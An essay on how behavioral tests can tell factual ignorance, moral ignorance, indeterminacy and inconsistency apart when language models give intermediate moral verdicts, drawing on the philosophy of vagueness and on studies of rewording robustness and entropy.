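# Behavioral tests for separating ignorance from indeterminacy in language model moral answers

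## Four reasons a model may give an intermediate moral verdict

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as who was at fault in a quarrel, whether to break a promise, or which of two patients should get an organ. Many of the answers are definite, but sometimes the model gives "permissible" and "impermissible" about equal probability, reports confidence near 50 percent, or replies that the case could go either way. Each of these counts here as an *intermediate verdict*.

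An intermediate verdict has at least four possible explanations. The model may lack a fact about the case. It may have every fact but not have worked out what follows from them. The question may have no definite answer. Or the model's answers may simply vary, with no view of the case behind them. All four can produce the same reply. Behavioral tests try to tell them apart by changing the wording, the facts, or how much room the model has to reason, and recording how its answers change, if at all. What such a test can show depends on exactly what each explanation claims, and one example from moral philosophy is enough to make those claims precise.

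### The amputation series

In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) starts from the judgments that it is impermissible to amputate a person's arm to save one other person's life, but permissible to do so to save a billion lives. She then asks how many lives it takes to make the amputation permissible. In a series of cases that runs from one life to a billion, adding one life each time, no case differs much from its neighbor, and it is hard to believe that a single extra life turns a wrong act into a permissible one. Philosophers call this a *sorites series*, after the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Between the clearly impermissible cases and the clearly permissible ones, there seem to be *borderline cases*, to which the word "permissible" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

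The series rests on some moral assumptions. A utilitarian who holds that one must always bring about the most pleasure may well approve of the very first amputation, and Schoenfield lists a version of that theory among those that rule out moral vagueness. She also grants that any particular judgment in the series may be controversial. Philosophers also dispute where the vagueness comes from. Schoenfield argues that if moral facts belong to the deep structure of the world, then so does the vagueness. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, works from the same series but attributes the vagueness to language. The term "borderline case" is neutral between these two views.

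### Four versions of one case

Suppose someone describes an amputation to a model and asks whether it is permissible, and the model answers "50 percent permissible". The model could give that answer for any of four reasons, depending on how the amputation is described.

In the missing-consent case, a surgeon takes a healthy woman's arm, which saves one other person's life. The description leaves out whether she agreed. If she did, the act looks like an extraordinary gift, but if she refused, it is the clear no at the start of the series. A model that can't tell which happened can reasonably give an intermediate verdict. This is *factual ignorance*, where the verdict is intermediate because the model lacks a non-moral fact that would settle it. A fact is non-moral in this sense if one could establish it without taking a position in ethics, for example from a signature or a witness.

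In the long-argument case, the description includes every relevant non-moral fact. The woman once joined a mutual-aid scheme whose members each promised to give up a limb if that were the only way to save another member. The scheme has saved her own life once. Now another member needs her arm and she refuses, and he turns out to have lied on his application. The example stipulates that sound moral principles settle the case, but only through a dozen steps, including deciding whether anyone can bind herself in advance to bodily harm, whether having already accepted benefits changes that, and whether one member's fraud releases the others. A model that answers in one word has not taken those steps. This is *moral ignorance*, where the model has all the relevant non-moral facts and a correct moral answer exists, but the model has not found it. The stipulation is necessary because in any real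 case hard enough to need such an argument, somebody will doubt that the argument succeeds.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, a paper on how to act when morality does not settle what to do, Williams illustrates the same division with two choices. In the first, a person is uncertain about a fact. They don't know whether a button will give everyone a headache or put good food on the table, though they may be quite sure how good each result would be. In the second, the person is uncertain about value, because they know exactly what will happen to Alpha when she enters a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life but not whether such a life is a good one.

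In the middle case of the amputation series, the woman refuses and the surgeon would save a thousand people, where a thousand stands for whatever number really falls in the middle. This is a case of *indeterminacy*, which means that the question has no determinate answer even when all the non-moral facts are in and all the reasoning is done. (Epistemicists reject this definition because they hold that a borderline case has an answer which nobody can know, a view that *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends for moral terms.) Williams separates indeterminacy from factual ignorance with a pair of examples. In the first, a man half remembers a party and is unsure whether he promised Mary his vote. In the second, he remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and he was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. He might say "maybe I promised" in both cases,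 but he could learn more from a recording only in the first.

In the last case, the coin-toss case, the woman refuses, one life is at stake, and the description is complete, so the act is plainly wrong by the assumptions of the series. The model answers yes about half the time, and that proportion shifts when "remove" replaces "amputate" or the two options switch order. This is *inconsistency*, meaning that the answers vary with sampling or wording in ways that reflect no stable attitude to the case. Variation alone does not establish inconsistency, because a model with a steady probability of one half for "permissible" will also give both answers over many repetitions, just as a forecaster who steadily believes that the chance of rain is one half may alternate when forced to say "rain" or "no rain". The evidence for inconsistency therefore has to come from how the split changes, compared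 with the model's noise floor, the rate at which it changes its verdict when asked the identical question again.

### Why "contested" is a different kind of property

Many of the studies that bear on these explanations sort their questions by whether they are *contested*, meaning that informed people disagree on them. Whether a question is contested does not establish which of the four explanations applies. People can disagree over a question that has a determinate answer because they differ on the facts or because interest or ideology biases their judgment. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* reports both among the explanations that moral realists give of ethical disagreement. People can also agree that a question has no determinate answer. Dougherty's example is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing his interest in string. Two people asked whether Cornelius is a kitten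 will soon agree that he is a borderline case.

People can also disagree about a question without being individually undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared humans with language models on who should receive a single donor kidney. One experiment put 14 pairs of patients, differing in age, drinking and number of dependents, to eight models from 2024 and 2025, 60 times each. Among the human participants, 17.3 percent of responses went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent for the models. When a further experiment added a way to express indecision, such as flipping a coin, the models rarely used it. A question can therefore divide people while a model's verdict stays far from the middle, so human disagreement is a poor stand-in for what goes on in the model.

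### How to read a verdict from a model

There are three common ways to get a number such as "fifty-fifty" from a model, and they can give different results for the same case.

The most direct method uses *token probabilities*. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the question demands a one-word answer, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the model writes anything. If each is 0.45 and other words share the remaining 0.10, rescaling the two to sum to one gives an even split. The method needs access to the probabilities, which some companies withhold. It also assumes that the first token is the verdict. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the counterexample of a reply that begins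 "A possible answer could be C", which is scored as option A. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings with the answers that models went on to write, and found that the two differed more than 60 percent of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the verdict token also reflects that reasoning.

*Repeated sampling* requires no access to token probabilities, because the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used this method on 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They mapped each written reply to one of two actions and used the share of replies favoring an action to estimate its probability, which they call the action likelihood. For one-token answers, the shares should approximate the token probabilities, as *Implicit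 and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) also notes, but chance and sampling settings can cause them to differ. In 15 samples, a model with a true probability of one half will produce anywhere from 4 to 11 yeses about 96 percent of the time. The shares also depend on *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favors likely tokens. At temperature 1 they follow the model's own probabilities, but lower temperatures exaggerate its leanings. At 0.4, for example, a one-token answer with a 60 percent probability comes up about 73 percent of the time.

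*Stated confidence* is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It can be collected from any model, but it may not measure what it seems to measure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions that have answer keys and rate their confidence, and later let them either commit to each answer or reply "I don't know". For four models that answer without a reasoning stage, he scored each kind of confidence by how often a correct answer received a higher value than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Confidence on a labeled scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65, and it was a better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage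 points above token-probability confidence on the same items. None of these were moral questions, but the results suggest that a stated "50 percent" on an amputation may reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer and carry little information about the strength of the case on either side. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the ranking of these signals can change with the method of comparison, so it is unsettled which is better.

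With moral questions, it may also be unclear what a model's stated confidence refers to. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) put 31 trolley problems to a small open model, all about harming one person to save five, and collected one reply to each. Nineteen replies recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 gave no definite recommendation. A confidence number for one of those 11 could be the probability that intervening is right, or it could be confidence that no recommendation is called for. A model sure that the mid-series case has no answer might report 50 percent on the first reading and 95 on the second. Offering more options than yes and no helps somewhat. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) took everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where commenters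 can vote "no one is at fault" or, separately, "more information needed", and gave models the same choices. The second label fits the missing-consent case exactly, but models seldom used it when they had to pick a label, and gave it mainly when they could answer freely.

### Entropy

To compare verdicts across many cases, researchers usually compress the probabilities into one number, their *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question where the model answers yes with probability *p*, it is

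$$H = -\left[p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

and its unit is the bit. If *p* is 0.5, both logarithms equal −1 and the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If *p* is 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If the model always gives the same answer, the entropy is 0. With more than two options the maximum rises, so some researchers divide by it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do this for their five verdict labels, and a model that splits evenly between two of the five then scores 0.43. On 15 samples per case at temperature 0.4, their four models averaged between 0.04 (GPT-4.1) and 0.16 (DeepSeek V3). Individual cases could be much more divided, but on the whole these models of 2024 and 2025 repeated themselves.

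Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, but not why. *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of dilemmas between humans and androids, uses entropy to calculate a "certainty" score, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a model that always makes the same choice. All four amputation cases would score 0, although only some of them involve uncertainty. Scherrer and colleagues were more careful. They write that high entropy across several wordings of a question may come from inconsistent responses, a question that is ambiguous to the model, or both. A model that answers yes 95 percent of the time to one wording and 5 percent of the time to another averages 50 percent, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, even though it is close to certain under either wording alone.

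### Three claims about indeterminacy

If a model keeps giving an intermediate verdict on the mid-series case no matter what the tester does, reporting that the case is indeterminate "for the model" conflates three separate claims.

The first claim, about morality, is that there is no determinate answer to whether a surgeon may take an unwilling woman's arm to save a thousand people. The second, about what the model represents, is that the model in some way treats the case as having no answer, rather than an answer it doesn't know, and that this difference affects what it does. The third, about training, is that the texts and human feedback that shaped the model may have pushed it firmly toward "no" for one life and "yes" for a billion, but never either way for a thousand. Its dispositions are then unsettled for a thousand, and the model need not represent the question as unanswerable, or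 represent anything about whether it has an answer.

Each of the four reasons can hold without the others. A model may have learned to write "there is no right answer here" about anything controversial, including questions that have one. Training may also give a model a settled verdict on a question that has no determinate answer. Scherrer and colleagues found that some 2023 models showed clear preferences in scenarios written so that neither action was clearly better. One would also expect a model's dispositions to be unsettled wherever training examples were scarce, whether the moral question is hard, easy or has no determinate answer.

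Behavioral tests observe what the model does, so they bear directly only on the second and third claims. Using them to support the claim about morality requires a further premise, that the model is a good judge of which moral questions have answers, and nobody has a set of known answers to check that against. Charles Sanders Peirce, in a 1902 dictionary entry, defined a vague proposition as one where the speaker's habits of language leave it open whether a case falls under it. If habits of use fix what "permissible" means, unsettled habits could make the moral question itself unsettled, and a model's behavior might then be more direct evidence about morality. But the relevant habits would be those of the community of speakers, and a model's dispositions are at best a distorted record of them.

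### Relative and absolute borderline cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes *relative* from *absolute* borderline cases, a distinction it credits to the philosopher Roy Sorensen. This distinction applies directly to the four cases. A case is a relative borderline case if a given method of inquiry fails to settle it, though another might. For example, people looking at a boy may be unable to tell whether he is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, use a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter.

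The missing-consent case is borderline relative to its description, and adding one sentence to the description would resolve it. The long-argument case is borderline relative to a quick answer, and longer reasoning would settle it. Only the mid-series case is borderline in an absolute sense, because neither more detail nor more reasoning would resolve it. In the coin-toss case, the act is plainly wrong and the model's intermediate verdict is an error.

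Any test can try only particular added facts and a limited amount of reasoning. If the verdict stays intermediate, the case is borderline relative to the methods tried. No finite list of failures proves that every possible method would fail, so the evidence for indeterminacy is always indirect. By contrast, if one added fact moves the verdict for the right reason, that is good direct evidence of factual ignorance. The encyclopedia entry warns against giving up too soon, using the example of where a snake's tail begins. One can find the tail by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

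Someone asking a model for advice needs this distinction to know what to do next. If they are ignorant of a fact, they can find it out, here by asking the woman whether she agreed. If they are morally ignorant, they can think more or consult someone who has already thought the question through. If they know that the question is indeterminate, then, as Williams observes, gathering evidence and wondering about the answer both seem out of place. Calling the missing-consent case a gray area ends an inquiry that one phone call would have completed, while asking for more information about the mid-series case sends the user after facts that cannot help. A confident verdict on the mid-series case is also a problem. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that when a model forces a borderline case into a crisp label, the user never learns that there was a gray zone.

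People still have to decide what to do when the moral answer is indeterminate. A man who knows that he only half promised Mary his vote still has to vote for somebody. Schoenfield notes that nobody worries about an apple that is neither clearly red nor clearly orange, but people do worry about an act that may or may not be permissible.

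## Whether indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance

Epistemicists reject the definition of indeterminacy given above, because they deny that any moral question lacks a determinate answer. They hold that there is an exact smallest number of lives for which the surgeon may take the woman's arm, and that nobody can find out what it is. If they are right, there is no indeterminacy for a test to detect. A model that gives an intermediate verdict when a thousand lives are at stake would meet the definition of moral ignorance, because it has all the non-moral facts and has failed to find a correct answer.

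*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1994) compares the usual picture of a vague concept to a blurred shadow, with the borderline cases in the fuzzy band around its edge. Epistemicists think the edge is sharp and only seems blurred because people don't know exactly where it is.

### The argument for a hidden boundary

This sounds extravagant, but the argument for it is short:

1. The amputation is impermissible if it saves one life and permissible if it saves a billion.
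2. For every number of lives in between, the amputation is either permissible or not permissible.
3. Therefore, some number is the smallest that makes it permissible. (Go up the series from one life and stop at the first permissible case.)
4. Nobody can know which number it is.
5. Therefore, an undecided verdict on a borderline case is due to ignorance of the answer.

The opening judgments about amputation are open to dispute, but anyone who rejects them can usually build another series. Schoenfield also describes a father, Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and at around 30 seconds it becomes unclear whether he may.

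Some philosophers reject the claim that each amputation is either permissible or not. People do hesitate over claims of that form, such as the claim that a paint chip halfway between red and orange is either red or not red. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that this hesitation is poor evidence against such claims, though he is not an epistemicist. People will accept that every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange, and that Arcturus is such a star, yet balk at the conclusion that Arcturus is red or orange. Dorr thinks they balk because the conclusion invites the question "which?", and they have no straightforward answer. A scientist who works out from an alien's eyes that its sun must be red or orange has no such trouble, because she can answer "I don't know".

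One can also accept that there is a smallest number and deny that anyone is ignorant of it. Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many candidate precise meanings, and that a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. "Some number of lives is the smallest that makes the amputation permissible" is true on every candidate. "That number is 1,000" is true on at most some of them, so it is neither true nor false, and there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of. Epistemicists reply that the gap between true and false leads to a contradiction. *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) sets out the steps. Suppose that "the amputation is permissible" is neither true nor false. Since the sentence is true exactly when the amputation is permissible, and it isn't true, the amputation is not permissible. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition. Supervaluationists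 can avoid the contradiction only by using a stricter notion of truth, on which "it is true that the amputation is permissible" means more than "the amputation is permissible".

Epistemicists must also explain why the boundary is unknowable. Timothy Williamson, whose 1994 book *Vagueness* is the leading defense of the view, argued that tiny changes in how people use a word such as "tall" would move its boundary. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly could therefore easily have been wrong, so the guess would not be knowledge. As Gamester points out, this explanation fits moral words badly. If another community calls substantially different acts "wrong", it seems to disagree with us about ethics, but on Williamson's account the two communities would mean different things by the word. This seems to me the weakest step for morality in particular, though Hawthorne argues in *Moral Vagueness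 and Epistemicism* that the recent objections fail, and Domosławski (2022), in a doctoral thesis, extends Williamson's account of meaning to moral terms.

### Two reasons for not answering

Dorr argues against the conclusion that borderline verdicts are due to ignorance. He asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and whether there is intelligent life on other planets in the galaxy. People are reluctant to answer yes or no to either question. They lack a fact about the planets, and someone who had it would answer. But even someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would not want to say yes or no.

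He sharpens the contrast by holding the speaker's information fixed. A woman can see a glass just well enough to tell that it is between 60 and 70 percent full, and she is talking to someone who can't see it. If her listener asks whether it is at least 65 percent full, she should say "I don't know". If he asks whether it is pretty full, "I don't know" would mislead him, because he would think that she couldn't see the glass very well. "Yes" would make him imagine a fuller glass and "no" an emptier one, so "sort of" or "about two-thirds" is a better answer.

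An epistemicist can accept all of these observations. Listeners usually take "I don't know" to mean that a closer look would help, so the phrase is misleading when applied to a boundary that no closer look could reveal. The contrast would then be between ignorance that a closer look could remove and ignorance that it could not.

Dorr himself also shows that his position conflicts with an assumption made by nearly everyone who writes on vagueness, that nobody can know the answer to an indeterminate question. On that assumption, the woman does not know that the glass is pretty full. Someone is ignorant of something if it is true and they do not know it. So if she is not ignorant here, the glass is not pretty full. The same reasoning about "not pretty full" shows that it is pretty full, which is a contradiction. Dorr therefore gives up the assumption and says that it is indeterminate whether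 she knows. In the amputation series, this means that a surgeon who has every relevant fact may neither clearly know nor clearly fail to know that she is permitted to operate.

The explanation that appeals to misleading a listener is also harder to apply to morality. Someone who asks about the glass wants to know how much water it holds, and "about two-thirds" tells him. Someone who asks about the amputation may already know that it would save a thousand lives and still want to know whether it is permissible. Schoenfield makes a similar point against theories that tie the meaning of vague words to speakers' purposes. Dorr does have an answer for cases where nobody would be misled. He thinks speakers lack firm dispositions to say yes or no in borderline cases because such dispositions would have misled people in ordinary conversation and been lost.

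He also describes a determinate question that a careful speaker would not answer with a bare yes or no. If a glass contains only a few drops, the literal answer to "is there water in the glass?" is yes, but "yes" alone suggests that there is much more water. A model might hedge on a moral question for the same reason, so a reply of "sort of" does not by itself show that the model treats the question as indeterminate.

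### Vagueness in the world or in words

Starting from moral realism, Schoenfield argues by elimination that moral vagueness is in the world. Her moral realism includes the claim that moral truths are necessary and do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. She counts vagueness as being in the world if it would remain even for an omniscient being who spoke a perfect language.

Suppose the vagueness is in the word "permissible", and imagine a community that uses the word slightly more liberally than English speakers do. Its members apply it to a parent who looks away for 50 seconds, while English speakers call that impermissible. On what Schoenfield calls the shifty view, the word has a slightly different meaning there, as "bald" would if people used it more liberally. She objects that a couple agonizing over whether they may have an abortion at 150 days could then settle the matter with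 a survey of how their neighbors use "permissible", and such a survey does not seem able to settle it.

The rigid view, by contrast, is that small differences in usage do not change the meaning. Something else must then fix it, perhaps that one property is the most natural candidate or the best suited to guide action. But if a single precise property is the best candidate, "permissible" is not vague. If several properties tie and usage chooses among them, the meaning shifts with usage after all. She also rejects the version in which usage cannot narrow the tie, and she uses the problem with meanings that shift with usage against Williamson's epistemicism. The remaining option is that the vagueness is in the world. She offers no positive defense of this option, and grants that readers who find it unacceptable could give up realism or moral vagueness instead.

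Sud defends a rigid view. He holds that "wrong" gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, for example in deciding whom to blame. Two communities that give the word this role can mean the same thing by it while applying it slightly differently. Sud argues that it can still be indeterminate which precise property the word refers to. A realist who accepts this must also accept a great many precise moral properties, one for each way of drawing the line, and Sud concedes that the available accounts of where these properties come from may not be attractive.

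Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, and Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, defend the shifty view by denying that the survey would settle anything. If a man is a borderline case of "tall", learning his exact height does not settle whether he is tall, and Abasnezhad thinks that data about usage are no more help. If the survey did find clear agreement, that would show the case had never been borderline. He adds that this reply also saves Williamson's epistemicism. However, an epistemicist can't use it unchanged, because on that view usage does fix a boundary. Hawthorne's version, as Wen reports it, suits epistemicism better, because one could learn from a survey which property "permissible" picks out and still not know whether a particular abortion has that property.

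A language model has learned from a far larger record of usage than any survey could provide. If the shifty view were right and Schoenfield's objection to it failed, that record might in principle be evidence of where "permissible" applies. On Schoenfield's own view, it could at most show what people think.

### If moral judgments are not descriptions

The theories so far treat moral judgments as descriptions of acts. Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. Gamester admits that this makes vagueness hard to explain, because expressivists don't start with moral facts that could be fuzzy or candidate meanings that usage could fail to decide between. Gamester therefore asks what people are thinking when they judge a moral question to be indeterminate. He answers that they think the non-moral facts, given the correct moral principles, do not warrant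 a verdict either way. Someone who judges Darryl's 30 seconds indeterminate thinks that no further fact would help, whereas in the missing-consent case one more fact would.

Gamester then proposes a test for when such judgments are correct. A verdict is stable if it would survive every later change that the inquirer counts as an improvement, such as learning more or becoming more coherent. A moral claim is determinately correct if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. The question is indeterminate if no stable verdict is available, or if reasonable inquirers could reach opposite stable verdicts. Indeterminacy is a much stronger condition than being contested, because people who disagree now might still converge with more facts or thought.

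One consequence is that reasonable inquirers could eventually discover any determinate moral answer. Realists may well object that moral truth should not depend on what anyone could discover. Gamester says his case is not "iron-clad", but he sees little reason to posit answers that the best possible inquiry would miss.

### What inquiry could settle

There is a way to describe the mid-series case that does not require choosing among these theories.

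| View | Is there a determinate answer at a thousand lives? | Why inquiry would not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, but an unknowable one | The boundary is beyond what people can know |
| Vagueness in the world | No | The moral facts themselves are unsettled |
| Vagueness in language | No | The candidate meanings of "permissible" disagree about the case |
| Dorr's no-ignorance view | No | A speaker with all the facts would still avoid yes and no |
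| Gamester's expressivism | No | Reasonable inquirers have no single stable verdict to reach |

All of them can distinguish questions that inquiry could settle from questions it could not. Under factual ignorance, learning a non-moral fact would settle the verdict. Under moral ignorance, more reasoning would, and under indeterminacy, neither would. Epistemicists can accept this division and still call indeterminacy an incurable kind of ignorance. Gamester suspects that whether to call it genuine indeterminacy may be just a choice of label.

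"Inquiry would not settle it" is better wording than "nobody could know the answer", which would exclude Dorr, who thinks it can be indeterminate whether someone knows. The inquiry must also be the kind that people can carry out, because epistemicists can accept that a superhuman being could find the boundary. The restated category is broader than the original, because it would also include any moral questions whose determinate answers are too hard for anyone to reach, and those would look the same as the thousand-life amputation.

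A behavioral test can target at most this distinction, and cannot decide between epistemicism and its rivals. Wright (2003), in *Rosenkranz on Quandary, Vagueness and Intuitionism*, treats it as a basic fact about vagueness that competent speakers never feel confident drawing a line in a sorites series. Epistemicists say this is because nobody can know where the line is, while their rivals say there is no determinate line to know. A model that stays undecided at a thousand lives, whatever facts or reasoning it receives, fits both explanations. If a model confidently drew the line at 1,204 lives, an epistemicist could call that a guess and a rival an arbitrary choice.

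Asking the model whether the question has an answer does not help, since its reply may only repeat a philosophical position from its training. Experiments on human speakers might help to show whether Stephen Schiffer is right that people have a distinct kind of partial belief about borderline cases. Even if he is, that would be a fact about people's attitudes, and the cases might still have hidden answers.

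For many purposes the dispute may not matter. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that theories of vagueness matter less to legal theory and practice than people often think, and someone can likewise decide whether to look for more facts about an amputation without choosing a theory. But the dispute could matter to the surgeon, because if epistemicism is true, operating to save a thousand people may be determinately wrong, and she has no way to find out.

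## Whether the verdict survives repetition and rewording

A tester needs to know whether a model gives an intermediate verdict reliably before asking why it gives that verdict. If "50 percent permissible" becomes a firm no when "remove" replaces "amputate", it makes little sense to ask which fact the model was missing or whether the question has an answer. Repeating and rewording the question is the easiest way to check, and researchers have tried both on thousands of moral questions.

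### How the test works

The tester first asks the same question many times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The variation among these answers is the noise floor. Next, the tester rewords the question without changing anything that matters morally, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "doctor" or listing "no" before "yes". If the answers vary more across wordings than across repetitions, the wording is affecting them.

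A model that steadily answers yes half the time will still contradict itself, so the tester should compare the share of yeses under each wording instead of counting changed verdicts. This comparison takes many answers. If the model's true probability of yes is one half under both of two wordings, chance alone can make the shares differ by up to about 36 percentage points (the 95 percent limit) with 15 answers per wording, and by up to about 14 points with 100.

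Randomizing the order of the options, a common precaution, can hide the inconsistency the tester is looking for. A model that always picks the first option will split evenly between yes and no when the order is random, so it will look consistently undecided. To catch this, the tester has to measure the split separately for each order.

Three of the four amputation cases should pass the test, and only the coin-toss case should fail. In the missing-consent case, rewording the question doesn't reveal whether the woman agreed, so the model should stay near 50 percent under every wording. It should also stay there in the mid-series case, because rewording an indeterminate question doesn't make it determinate. The same is true of the long-argument case, as long as the model still has to answer in one word and the new wording doesn't hint at a step of the argument. A steady split is therefore evidence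 against inconsistency, at least for the wordings tried, but it does not favor indeterminacy over either kind of ignorance.

An unstable split is also hard to interpret, because moral ignorance can produce one too. Someone who has not worked through the long argument may lean toward whichever consideration the wording brings to mind.

### Steady uncertainty about easy questions

Scherrer and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios in which human annotators judged one of two actions clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian rather than driving into him. Another 680 have no clearly better action, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. They gave the models every scenario in six forms, three templates with the options in either order, and collected five or ten answers to each form.

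Their measures separate uncertainty under a single wording from disagreement between wordings. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability of choosing the first action under wording *i*, and *p̄* is the average over *n* wordings, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here *H* is entropy and *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under one wording are from the average across wordings. In the earlier example of 95 percent yes under one wording and 5 percent under another, the total of 1 bit consists of 0.29 bits of uncertainty within a wording and 0.71 bits of disagreement between wordings. If the model answers yes half the time under both wordings, the whole bit is uncertainty within a wording.

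Some of the smallest models were uncertain even about the scenarios with a clearly better action, and the two measures show that their uncertainty took different forms. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain under each wording but inconsistent, changing their answers with the template or the order of the options. The smallest models from Google and the research group BigScience were uncertain under each wording and fairly consistent across them. If uncertainty that persists across wordings were a sign of indeterminacy, these results would suggest that even questions about as easy as whether to stop for a pedestrian have no determinate answer.

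Part of this steadiness may come from the scoring. When a model gave no valid answer to a particular form of a scenario, the researchers recorded its probability as 0.5. They attribute some of the uncertainty on easy scenarios to models not following the instructions. A probability near one half can therefore mean that the model never answered the question, and a tester can only find this out by reading the replies.

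### Rewording everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a more recent version on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. They gave each original post three times to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and took the most common of the three verdicts as the reference. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Changes of point of view retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's slang. (Six further edits added persuasive remarks, which bring in new information and so test something else.)

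The entropy averages given earlier for these models come from 200 of the posts, which the researchers put to each model 15 times without any rewording. The normalized formula is

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k* out of the five available. One stray answer in 15 gives 0.15, which is about the average for DeepSeek V3.

The noise floor in the study is the share of posts on which a model's three runs did not all agree, and it ranged from 4 percent to 13 percent. Surface edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of these edits is largely within the noise. But the two rates measure different things, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the majority. If a model gives one verdict with probability *q* and another with probability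 1 − *q*, its three runs will disagree with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). A fourth run on the same text will differ from the majority with probability *q*(1 − *q*)[1 + 4*q*(1 − *q*)], which is between one third and two thirds of the first figure. For *q* = 0.9, the probabilities are 27 percent and 12 percent.

The third column of the table uses these limits to estimate how many verdicts would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again. The estimate assumes that a model gives at most two different verdicts on any one post.

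| Model | Three runs not all the same | Changes expected from asking again | Changes after surface edits | Changes after a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

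In this comparison, surface edits had a small effect on every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3. Some of that effect may be reasonable, because some edits were less trivial than intended. In one of the published examples, the rewriting model removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and judged that all kept the core conflict, but one marked unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

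Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, well above any estimate of the noise. It also consistently moved verdicts away from blaming one party and toward blaming everyone or no one, whereas the changes after surface edits were roughly symmetrical. Still, 24.3 percent probably overstates how much the narrator's voice matters, because the instructions and the names of the verdicts changed along with the story. Models chose between the forum's acronyms for the original post, but between labels such as "Main_At_Fault" for the third-person version. A change of narrator can also be relevant evidence, since a reader may suspect that someone describing their own quarrel has left things out, and has less reason to suspect this of a neutral account. The researchers acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change morally relevant features, such as how prominent someone's intentions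 are.

Rewording changed a model's verdict most often on posts where the verdict already varied between runs of the same wording. The paper's abstract puts this correlation at 0.37 to 0.71, while its results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. The lower range is safer to use because, as reported there, the variation was measured on 14 runs and the changes against a separate run, so the same answers did not count twice. Even so, some correlation is unavoidable, because an evenly split model will often appear to change its verdict after an edit that had no effect.

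The paper also gives two figures for how often verdicts of "no one at fault" changed, 30.2 percent and 54.0 percent. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. It appears in a list where "other at fault" changes 8.9 percent of the time and each of the other main verdicts at least 29.8 percent. Since "other at fault" made up 55.6 percent of the original verdicts, those rates imply an overall rate of at least about 18 percent, but the paper reports 12.4 percent. The lower figure fits better, but it equals Qwen's rate for changes of point of view, so it may be a copying error. In both passages, "no one at fault" is the most fragile verdict.

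### Changing how the model has to answer

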